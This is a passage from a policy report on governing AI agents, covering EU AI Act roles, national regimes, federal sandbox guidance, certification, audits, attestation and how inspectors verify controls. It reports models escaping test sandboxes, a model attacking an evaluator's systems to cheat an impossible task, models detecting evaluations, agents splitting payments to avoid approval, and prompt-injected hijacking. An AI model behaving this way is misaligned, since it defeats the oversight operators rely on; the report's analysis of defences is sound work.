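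At the framework layer, by contrast, a rule can be precise, such as "Hold any payment above €10,000 until a person approves it." But any firm with a programmer can build a framework, and some firms don't know what they are running. TechInformed reports a survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. A security vendor commissioned the survey, so the figure may be too high, but even half that figure would make it hard to compile a register of deployers.

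Governments can regulate some infrastructure operators more easily than others. Banks and big cloud hosts are easy to find, and a law can describe their duties in terms of names, accounts and amounts. Websites are too numerous to supervise one by one, and many are abroad.

| | Weights | Framework | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a law can name | Model developers | Sellers of agent software, and firms that build their own | Banks, cloud hosts, websites |
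| How many | About five at the frontier | Unknown, possibly most firms | Few big banks and hosts, very many websites |
| Within reach? | Yes if they want to sell in the country, but not once people have downloaded the weights | Local firms yes, authors of free software hardly | Banks yes, foreign hosts and websites less so |
| Can the duty be precise? | For testing and reporting, yes; for good judgement, no | For permissions, approvals and logs, yes | For identity, destinations and amounts, yes |

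### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers companies that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based. It divides duties among three roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) tries to apply to agents. A *model provider* develops a general-purpose model, a *system provider* turns a model into a product, and a *deployer* uses the product under its own authority. For the invoice agent, these might be Anthropic, an accounting software company and the firm.

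Model providers must document their models and give the companies that build on them the information those companies need to comply. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A provider that expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold must notify the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission.

System providers have the heaviest duties, but mostly for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that certain other EU laws regulate, if it protects the safety of such a product, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the courts. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so most of the Act probably does not apply to the invoice agent, however much money it handles.

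The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible. A firm that handles invoices with a general assistant might therefore be using a high-risk system, while a firm with a dedicated invoice agent would not be, even if each agent had the same access to its firm's bank account.

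Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others. A main reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. Model providers' duties don't depend on those dates.

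### Why agents fit the roles badly

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, but they object that it treats risk as a product feature that somebody can assess before sale and trace to one of three parties. An agent's risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions it gets later. Suppose the accounting company sells an agent that reads invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to send. The firm that buys it then connects it directly to the bank. The product is the one the company assessed, but it can now lose €48,200 on its own.

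A recent amendment deals with part of this problem. If a firm changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, such as by having the invoice agent sift job applications, the firm takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then provide documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly said that the system must not be adapted in that way. The amendment applies only when the new purpose is high-risk, so it would not cover connecting the agent to the bank.

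The rules on human oversight also have a gap. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system for oversight and tell the deployer what measures to take. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for the deployer to put the provider's measures into practice. A provider could build an approval screen that the deployer never switches on. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a stop button is much use for an agent whose actions can't be reversed, since stopping the invoice agent doesn't bring back a payment.

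The Act gives some important parties no role. For example, a company that makes a payment tool for agents provides neither a model nor an AI system, so the Act leaves the company's duties mostly to contracts. The AI Office may draft voluntary template terms for those contracts.

Even the listed areas are hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from 2023, before the EU had settled the Act's final text, so the share may be lower now. But the legal analysis makes the Act's coverage look more complete than it is, because it concentrates on the agents the Act covers most fully, those that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk. The Act covers ordinary business agents much less.

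### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can meet their duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

For models with systemic risk, the Code requires providers to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must test each model as people will use it, including with tools and the software that turns it into an agent. They must also write a general safety framework, then a report on each model, and restrict or withhold any model whose risks are unacceptable.

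The Code sets fairly demanding requirements for testing but is much vaguer about the controls themselves. Providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art". The Code mentions ways to identify agents, protocols for communication between them and tools for monitoring incidents, but doesn't require any of these. It identifies loss of control as a danger but doesn't specify an emergency stop or an oversight procedure.

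The vagueness is reasonable because a rule that named the best defence of July 2025 would already be out of date. But vague wording also lets a provider choose a weak measure and defend it as suitable, and a regulator then needs enough expertise to disagree.

That expertise is scarce. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research. METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are competing for the same people.

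The Act may have prompted at least one useful disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in, and contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. But OpenAI also told the public, so its report to the AI Office doesn't prove that the Act prompted the disclosure. In other cases, a duty to report could be hard to prove because the Act requires a causal link between the model or system and the harm, and an agent's failure may involve a model, a tool and a permission from three different companies.

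### Six regimes compared

Other sets of rules share the EU's trouble with agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, October 2026) compares six: those of the EU, India, China and the US, plus two voluntary frameworks, from NIST and the international standards body ISO. It divides an AI system into eight layers, from the source data to the feedback after an action, and scores each set of rules from 0 to 3 at each layer.

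A regime scores 0 if nothing in it applies to the layer, 1 if it applies only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if it imposes a general duty, and 3 if it imposes a specific, enforceable duty aimed at that layer. The book's agent layer covers how an agent receives authority and passes it on to other agents, and its action layer covers what the agent then does. Both span the framework and infrastructure, while the model layer is close to the weights.

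| Regime | Model | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| US, federal and state | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST (voluntary) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ISO 42001 (voluntary) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the six regimes do not cover the agent layer. NIST's framework scores 1 because it mentions agents, and ISO's standard scores 1 because it lists autonomy as a risk factor. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, no instrument in the comparison defines delegation, a handover between agents or an authority to act.

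A hypothetical diagnostic agent in an Indian clinic illustrates a gap in existing rules. The agent can order further tests without asking anyone. It reads a note that the patient declines more testing, but books another test anyway. The agent could comply with the rules on medical devices and personal data, yet those rules would not have prevented the booking or ensured a record of why it happened.

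India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats an agent as a processor working for the company that instructs it. The company's duties under the Act concern the personal data the agent handles, so an agent that sends one company's money to the wrong company may not breach it. India's central bank goes further and has required lenders since May 2025 to tell borrowers the main factors in an automated decision. In August 2025 one of its committees also recommended a system for reporting AI incidents, but this is not yet mandatory.

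China regulates models more tightly. Providers must file with the authorities, pass an assessment and label generated content. In 2025, an official safety framework listed agents as a concern. Darapaneni and colleagues expect binding rules for agents, because China has legislated for each earlier generation of AI as it arrived.

The scores are the researchers' own interpretations, though they give a reason for each so that others can disagree. The averages deserve less weight, because the step from a passing mention to a general duty may not be the same size as the step from a general duty to a specific one. A more serious limitation is that the matrix mainly scores AI rules, while banking and trading laws already govern many of the things agents do. In the EU, for example, firms that trade by algorithm must have controls, test them and notify the authorities, whether or not the algorithm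 is an AI agent. Darapaneni and colleagues recognise this in a separate discussion of finance, where they conclude that the law covers the decision itself but not the delegation of trading authority from one agent to another.

A zero at the agent layer means that no AI rule specifies how a firm should give authority to an agent, but older rules still apply to some of what the agent does with that authority.

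### American states and federal advice

The US has no general federal law on AI agents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements all apply at the model layer. They make developers explain how they manage risk but don't cover how a firm configures its own agents, such as one that processes invoices.

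California's and New York's laws apply to developers based on their size rather than the intended use of their products. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in this because nobody has to guess what an agent is for. The disadvantage is that a small company can build a very capable agent on someone else's model and stay outside the law. The laws' effect will also depend on how officials implement them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices about implementation to influence other states and countries.

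At the federal level, the main tool is advice. NIST runs several projects that bear on agents, including the identity principles it published in October. NIST (2026) also lists "control overlays" for securing AI systems. An overlay adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, so that a firm doesn't have to work out which controls matter. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes a further task from the government's AI Action Plan, which is to include AI in the standards and plans that organisations use to respond to incidents.

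Voluntary advice can become binding in practice if customers or insurers insist on it. A large company might refuse to buy an agent that doesn't follow NIST's controls, or an insurer might charge more to cover one. This pressure works on honest deployers, who want the controls anyway, but not on an owner who operates through a shell company.

### Ten practices after the summer's escapes

In October 2026, after break-ins that summer by models under test, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for securing the sandboxes in which companies test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

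NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's new preferred term, for what most people call AI. The paper arranges its practices by the stages of an incident, but they are sorted by layer below.

| Where the practice mainly applies | Practices |
|---|---|
| Weights | None |
| Framework | Part of 1 (instructions that state the limits of the task) |
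| Infrastructure | Most of 1 (allowlists, a monitored gateway, single-use machines, limits on copying weights); 7 (check containment before restarting) |
| Framework and infrastructure together | 3 (watch for unexpected activity); 4 (test and secure the monitors); 5 (keep evidence); 6 (stop unwanted activity) |
| The company itself | 2 (prepare staff, with drills); 8 (coordinate with those affected); 9 (notify the government); 10 (inform the public) |

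None of the ten concerns what training should teach the model. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" and to design the systems around them accordingly. This is sensible for tests of models whose behaviour is still in doubt. It also keeps the advice concrete, since it is clear whether a company routes an agent's traffic through a monitored gateway.

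The practices target misalignment only. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so splitting €48,200 into five transfers to avoid approval would probably count. A hijacked agent's actions would not count, because the agencies treat a hijacker's hidden text as an instruction. The actions of the crooked owner's agent would not count either, because it follows its owner's instructions.

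The ten practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that the practices may suit deployers too. Their weakness is that they are voluntary. Ignoring this document breaks no rule, so a company could skip the ninth practice and never notify the government, and the government might not find out.

### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives ordinary firms more direct advice. According to CISA (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released it on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of those five countries.

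One of its scenarios resembles the invoice agent example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

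The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives advice for all three layers and specifies who should follow each part. Developers should use adversarial tests to find models that game their objectives. Developers and vendors should stop agents from changing their own privileges. Vendors and operators should isolate agents so that they can't write to their own logs, and should decide which actions need human approval instead of leaving that to the agent.

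The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this means the firm shouldn't let an agent pay suppliers, even with a good gateway. A firm that already saves two clerks' salaries by using the agent is unlikely to switch it off because of this advice, and no regulator can fine it for ignoring the advice. The more specific recommendations may have more effect because the firm can adopt them one at a time.

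### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Some AI companies want binding rules. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, says the proposals would require labs to carry out risk assessments, accept independent audits and host outside evaluators. Labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

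These duties do well on three of the four questions. The labs are few, US law can reach the American ones, and a 60-day wait is easy to state. It is less clear what counts as using a model to develop its successor. A lab whose engineers write code with its newest model every day would need to know whether that counts before it could comply.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes the suspicion that the big labs want rules that protect their position and keep out competitors. People on both sides of politics share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wrote in September that Trump was a fool to reject regulation, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

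Anthropic's earlier proposals provide a partial test of the charge. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up would be exempt, so the rules would burden Anthropic before a new competitor. Anthropic also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and opposes federal rules that override state laws unless they are at least as strong as its own proposals.

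That makes it hard to argue that the rules exist to crush small rivals. A subtler form of the charge still holds, because large labs know most about testing frontier models and so will strongly influence what counts as a good test. Gardhouse and colleagues report similar complaints in Europe, where critics said that leading US companies had privileged access as the Code of Practice neared completion. Noah's position seems the right response. A government can adopt a duty that a lab proposed and still have someone else write the tests.

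Support for the plan is uneven. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it had been poorly received outside Anthropic, but a day later Axios reported that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also calling for limits.

Even if Congress passed all of it, the plan would leave two gaps. US law can't easily bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, whose weights anyone can download. The proposals also cover only how labs build and release models, so a firm that gave its invoice agent far too much access wouldn't violate them. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed testing scheme that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline, and warned that the scheme would therefore depend on having enough evaluators. Giving the government power to block releases, which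 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports, would fix that legal weakness, but the government would still need enough staff to do the testing.

### What standards bodies do well and badly

Standards bodies are most effective when two machines have to follow the same conventions. For example, a payment fails if an agent presents a signed credential in a format the bank can't read. Companies and the regulator therefore want the same thing, and a test settles any dispute. This applies to standards for interfaces, identity and logs.

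Mallah (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how mature the controls are in *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute's reply to NIST. Limiting permissions and keeping audit logs are well understood, but too few agents use them. Some products limit how many agents an agent may create, but these limits follow no common standard. No validated method exists for detecting harmful coordination among many agents, so there is nothing yet to standardise.

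Mallah also finds that NIST's existing security standards help with access control and logging but offer little guidance on whose orders take priority when a user, a developer and another agent conflict. One remedy in the reply that a standards body is well equipped to develop is a "bill of materials" for agents, which lists a product's model, framework, tools and outside components in a common format, with their versions and known flaws. Such a list would show the invoice firm that its agent depends on a payment tool from a company the firm may never have heard of.

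It is much harder to set requirements for values and judgement. The European standard on accuracy explains how to measure it but doesn't set the minimum level a product needs to be sold. Accuracy has a clear meaning for software that sorts images, because each image has a correct label, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many of an agent's tasks have no correct answer. For example, reasonable firms would disagree about whether the accurate choice is to pay a bankrupt supplier's liquidator today or to wait for a clerk to confirm the liquidator's appointment.

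The Five Eyes guidance contains the same division. It tells operators to refuse any agent whose key isn't in a trusted registry, and there is almost no room to dispute whether an operator has done so. It also advises that agents "consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". Every developer could claim to meet that recommendation, including the developer of the agent that acted on the forged note.

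Industry supplies most members of the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, because universities and charities often lack the money to join or don't know that they can. This imbalance is tolerable when the committee is choosing a log format, but harder to defend when it decides how much unfairness or risk the public should accept, because the people affected have little say.

A standards body can sometimes replace a judgement with a procedure. No standard can define a suspicious invoice, but one could require a person to confirm every new bank account by telephoning a number already on file. The procedure is cruder than good judgement and will annoy some honest suppliers, but everyone knows what it requires. New Business points firms to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents. Such procedures would fit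 naturally in standards of this kind.

### Regulating the screen

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating what the user sees. Governments already require marketing emails in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada to include a simple way to unsubscribe, and European websites to ask for consent to use personal data. A rule requiring a button is easy to write. It can also force changes to the agent framework, because a "stop" button works only if the framework can stop the agent.

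The researchers examined 22 agent systems and found six features that a law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- a "watch mode" that makes the user supervise work on sensitive sites, such as a bank's
- rules that the user can set, for example on when to ask for approval
- a memory that the user can read and edit
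- a display showing that the agent runs in a sandbox, and whether anything seems to have leaked out

One suggestion is to start with requirements that companies have the least reason to meet on their own. Many products already show the agent's plan because customers like it. Few show the condition of the sandbox, so a legal duty to show it would change more.

This approach also reaches sellers of agent software, who are not covered by most AI rules and are far fewer than deployers. But a display helps only if it is accurate and somebody looks at it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the displayed reasoning may not match what drives the model, that a poor measure could make a leaking sandbox look secure, and that people assigned to watch become distracted. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let most of the dangerous commands through even though they could see them.

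The invoice agent works through the night with nobody at a screen. For that kind of agent, the useful items on the list are the user's own rules and the power to interrupt, which a clerk can set up in advance. All six features also serve the user, even when the user is the owner with the shell company, who can use a clear view of the agent's plans to confirm that the money is on its way.

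## How can an outsider check that a control is there and works?

Suppose an insurer offers to cover the invoice firm against fraud if the firm's agent can pay only accounts that a clerk has entered. The firm says it has such a rule. The insurer then has to check that the rule exists, that it applies to the agent making today's payments, and that it stops payments to accounts no clerk has entered.

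Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A copy of the rule proves that somebody wrote it, but the firm may have left enforcement switched off, or may run a second agent that the insurer never sees. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing, said of the Hugging Face break-in that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. A rule that is in force can still fail, for instance because it compares suppliers' names and ignores account numbers.

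### Testing what a model does

An inspector can't look up a rule in a model's weights. Kumar and Jha (2026) point out in *The Missing Layer* that once a developer has trained written principles into a model, no specification exists apart from the weights for anyone to audit or track between versions. Inspectors therefore rely on behavioural evaluation, in which they put the model in chosen situations and count how often it behaves in each way.

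AISI researchers tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so those refusals reduce the number of useful trials.

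The number of trials limits what a pass can show. Suppose the inspector sends the invoice agent 300 forged invoices and it catches them all. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so the inspector can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This is the same 3/*n* rule as in the Siren sandbox tests. Any lower rate is still possible, so a firm that receives 1,000 forged invoices could still pay ten of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the agent fails once in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

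The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred copies of a forged note that differ only in letterhead are closer to one trial than to 300. Researchers also often have no consensus on how to characterise a single agent's failures or measure how often they happen, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026).

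### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such a model might behave just as well in real use, but its test score can't show whether it does. More trials don't help, because 30,000 clean runs would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

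Models can also cheat on a test. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating across its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

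One response is to keep checking after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic ran before using the model more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants control to depend mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For the insurer, that would mean testing the agent once and then reviewing a sample of its real payments every month.

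An inspector with access to the weights could also look for patterns in the model's internal activity that appear when it detects signs of a test, suppress those patterns, and see whether its behaviour changes. They could retrain a copy to find out how easily further training removes its restraints. Neither method would prove that the control works, because researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model.

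Training records would help show what the developer rewarded. If the grader took points off whenever the agent paid into a changed account without asking, the inspector has some evidence that the developer tried to teach it to ask first. The records might also show that the model was trained on the inspector's test. A developer is unlikely to give an insurer this kind of access, because a leak of the model's weights would be disastrous for the developer. A government institute with good security has a better chance of getting it.

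### Reading and testing the framework

Framework code is easier to inspect because an outsider can read it. A code review can show whether the account rule exists, whether any route to the bank bypasses it, and what happens if the check crashes. A configuration review covers settings such as who may edit the supplier file and which tools need approval.

The inspector can then run a conformance test, which sends the framework requests with known right answers:

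- a payment to an account that a clerk entered, which should pass
- a payment to an unknown account, which should fail
- a payment to an account that the agent added after reading an email, which should fail
- five payments of €9,640 to one supplier on the same day, which should stop at the daily cap

A coded rule gives the same decision whenever the facts are the same, so an inspector needs only one run per case, rather than the 300 trials for a model. If the framework uses another model to judge the request, the inspector needs repeated trials again.

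Kumar and Jha complain that each team that deploys an agent builds its own audit record format and policy language. An inspector who has learned to check one framework therefore has to start again with the next, and usually needs the seller's permission to read the code.

The firm can also change the code the day after the inspector leaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification scheme for agents, lists changes that should lead to a new assessment in *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board. They include a new model, new prompts or tools, and changes to credentials, payment authority or approval thresholds. The list is sensible, but it only works if the firm notices and reports its own changes. An owner who wants to pay a shell company would show the inspector one version of the code and run another.

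### Evaluators that disagree

An inspector checking whether a control works also needs a reliable way to score the results. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench and scored each one in several ways. Reddy and colleagues tested their airline checks on the same benchmark.

The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Real services that have no correct answer to compare with commonly use a language model to judge the conversation instead. Given the same conversation twice, the judge returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's verdict on only 56.2% of conversations. Getting the same verdict again would therefore not be good evidence to an inspector that the verdict was right.

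The most serious errors were forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 such cases.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Model as judge | 0 or 1 |
| Same judge, given the policy document | 0 or 1 |
| Stronger model as judge | 5 |
| Stronger model, given the policy document | 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations |
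| Simple rule with no model | 11 |

The conversations' polite endings seem to have misled the judges. The simple rule compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened, and did not use the conversation.

That comparison makes the rule look better than it would in practice, because the benchmark supplied the answer to whether a change was appropriate. A real firm would have to work that out for itself. The rule also doesn't check what the change was. If an invoice is due and the agent sends the money to a thief, the rule would pass it because a payment was expected and one occurred. Comparing final databases also misses some violations. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

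Im also tested three safeguards that could check evidence before a change, ask the agent to correct a rejected change, or stop and hand over to a person. They didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Reddy and colleagues' checks on the same benchmark helped, probably because they read the database directly. An inspector who confirmed only that Im's safeguards existed and were switched on would have approved them.

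### Attacking the infrastructure and reading its logs

To check a gateway or sandbox, an inspector can hire a penetration tester, who attacks the system with the owner's permission. For the invoice firm, the tester might try to reach the bank without going through the gateway, use the accounting service's "pay" button, or break out of the sandbox. A successful attack proves that the control fails. If every attack fails, a tester with more time or a more capable agent might still find a way through.

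Logs are evidence of what happened between inspections, but an inspector has to know who could have edited them. The bank's records are the best ones for the insurer because the firm can't alter them. The firm can also make tampering with its own log detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If an entry is then changed or deleted, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. The firm must regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody else, because otherwise it could alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints.

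AIUC recommends logging inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. According to Ansari, some model providers already authenticate tool calls and agent traces, but they have not yet deployed the stronger form that a third party could verify without relying on the provider.

Someone also has to search the logs well. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search its transcripts quickly, and it didn't find the January break-in until it prepared records for METR. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the logs.

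### Attestation: proof of what is running

Attestation is cryptographic evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software or model is running on a machine. It addresses the claim that reviews and tests handle worst, that the control the inspector examined is the one in use. In a typical design it works like this:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
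2. When a protected machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint can cover the framework, the payment rules and the model's weights.
3. The insurer sends a random number, so that the firm can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number together.
5. The insurer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it reviewed.

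If one line of the payment rule has changed, the fingerprints differ. An owner who shows the inspector one version and runs another would fail the check if the chip is sound and the fingerprint covers every part that matters. Settings the software loads later, such as today's list of approved accounts, need a separate record.

Attestation does not prove good behaviour. A model that pays every forged invoice still has a valid fingerprint, as does a payment rule with a mistake in it. The signature also does not show whether the firm has another agent. The bank could block payments from such an agent by refusing any payment that lacks fresh proof from an approved machine, but this would require the bank to take part.

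TRACE, an open standard that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, is meant to make such records portable, so that an inspector could read the same kind of record from any cloud host. OPAQUE, which sells the kind of computing that the standard needs, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. Poireault describes a signed record that links the machine's environment to the software it ran, the policies that applied, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used. Developers downloaded the reference software nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, though downloads are a poor guide to how many firms use it.

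Ansari estimates that attestation of a running model is two to three years away, even though the chips and cloud services it needs already exist. Google offers attested virtual machines but doesn't extend them to its hosted Gemini models, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions, because no important technology is missing. Ansari also considers attestation adequate against only two of the nine combinations of adversary and skill level to which it applies, and partly effective against six.

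A zero-knowledge proof would go further and prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Ansari estimates that this is five to ten years away, and no provider in the study offers it.

With its outside log of connections switched on, the Airlock prototype took about 11% longer than plain OpenShell. That slowdown seems bearable for an agent that mostly waits for its model. Approving updates may be a bigger burden, because every software update produces a new fingerprint and somebody has to review and approve each version before the insurer will accept it.

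### What developers disclose

Most outsiders can't run any of these checks, so they have to start from what developers publish. The AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, records how much developers publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Developers were more forthcoming about what their agents can do, and published capability benchmark scores for nine of them.

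Developers disclosed just as little about the outer layers. The researchers found that nine agents had a documented sandbox or virtual machine and seven had published framework code. HubSpot reports that a security company ran a penetration test on its Breeze agents but publishes neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell how well the agents did.

These figures cover only what companies have published about their controls, so an agent with no documented sandbox may still have one. The researchers didn't test the products. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Companies may also have published more since the cut-off almost a year ago. Even if a control exists, an outsider can't check it while the company keeps it secret.

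### What a certificate covers

Certification lets one inspector examine an agent on behalf of many customers. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers the agent as a working system, including its tools and permissions. ISO 42001 certification instead covers how a company manages its AI work, and ISO (2025) has separate rules for the bodies that audit this.

AIUC-1 requires controls that restrict an agent's tool calls, and requires outside experts to test those calls at least every three months. In AIUC's example, which is similar to the invoice agent, the risk is that an agent uses the wrong payment tool. The auditor looks at the tool's authorisation settings, transaction limits and call records, and testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions.

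The scheme is spreading in finance and software. BlackLine calls itself the first certified platform for financial operations run by agents (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). AICPA, the American accountants' body, has joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes certification from the side of Cursor, which makes a coding agent. The audit firm Schellman reviewed Cursor's controls, and testers ran several thousand scenarios in two rounds on a "representative enterprise configuration". Moras says Cursor passed but doesn't give the number of failures. If three thousand independent scenarios produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.1%, and any failures would raise it. Customers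 with different settings can't assume the result applies to them.

Some controls that an insurer would want are optional in AIUC-1, including human approval for sensitive actions, tamper-evident logs, and checksums (file fingerprints) that confirm which model is running. Without the logs and checksums, the certificate is much stronger evidence that a control existed during the audit than that it is in use today. If a firm changes its agent just after a quarterly test, nearly three months could pass before the next test.

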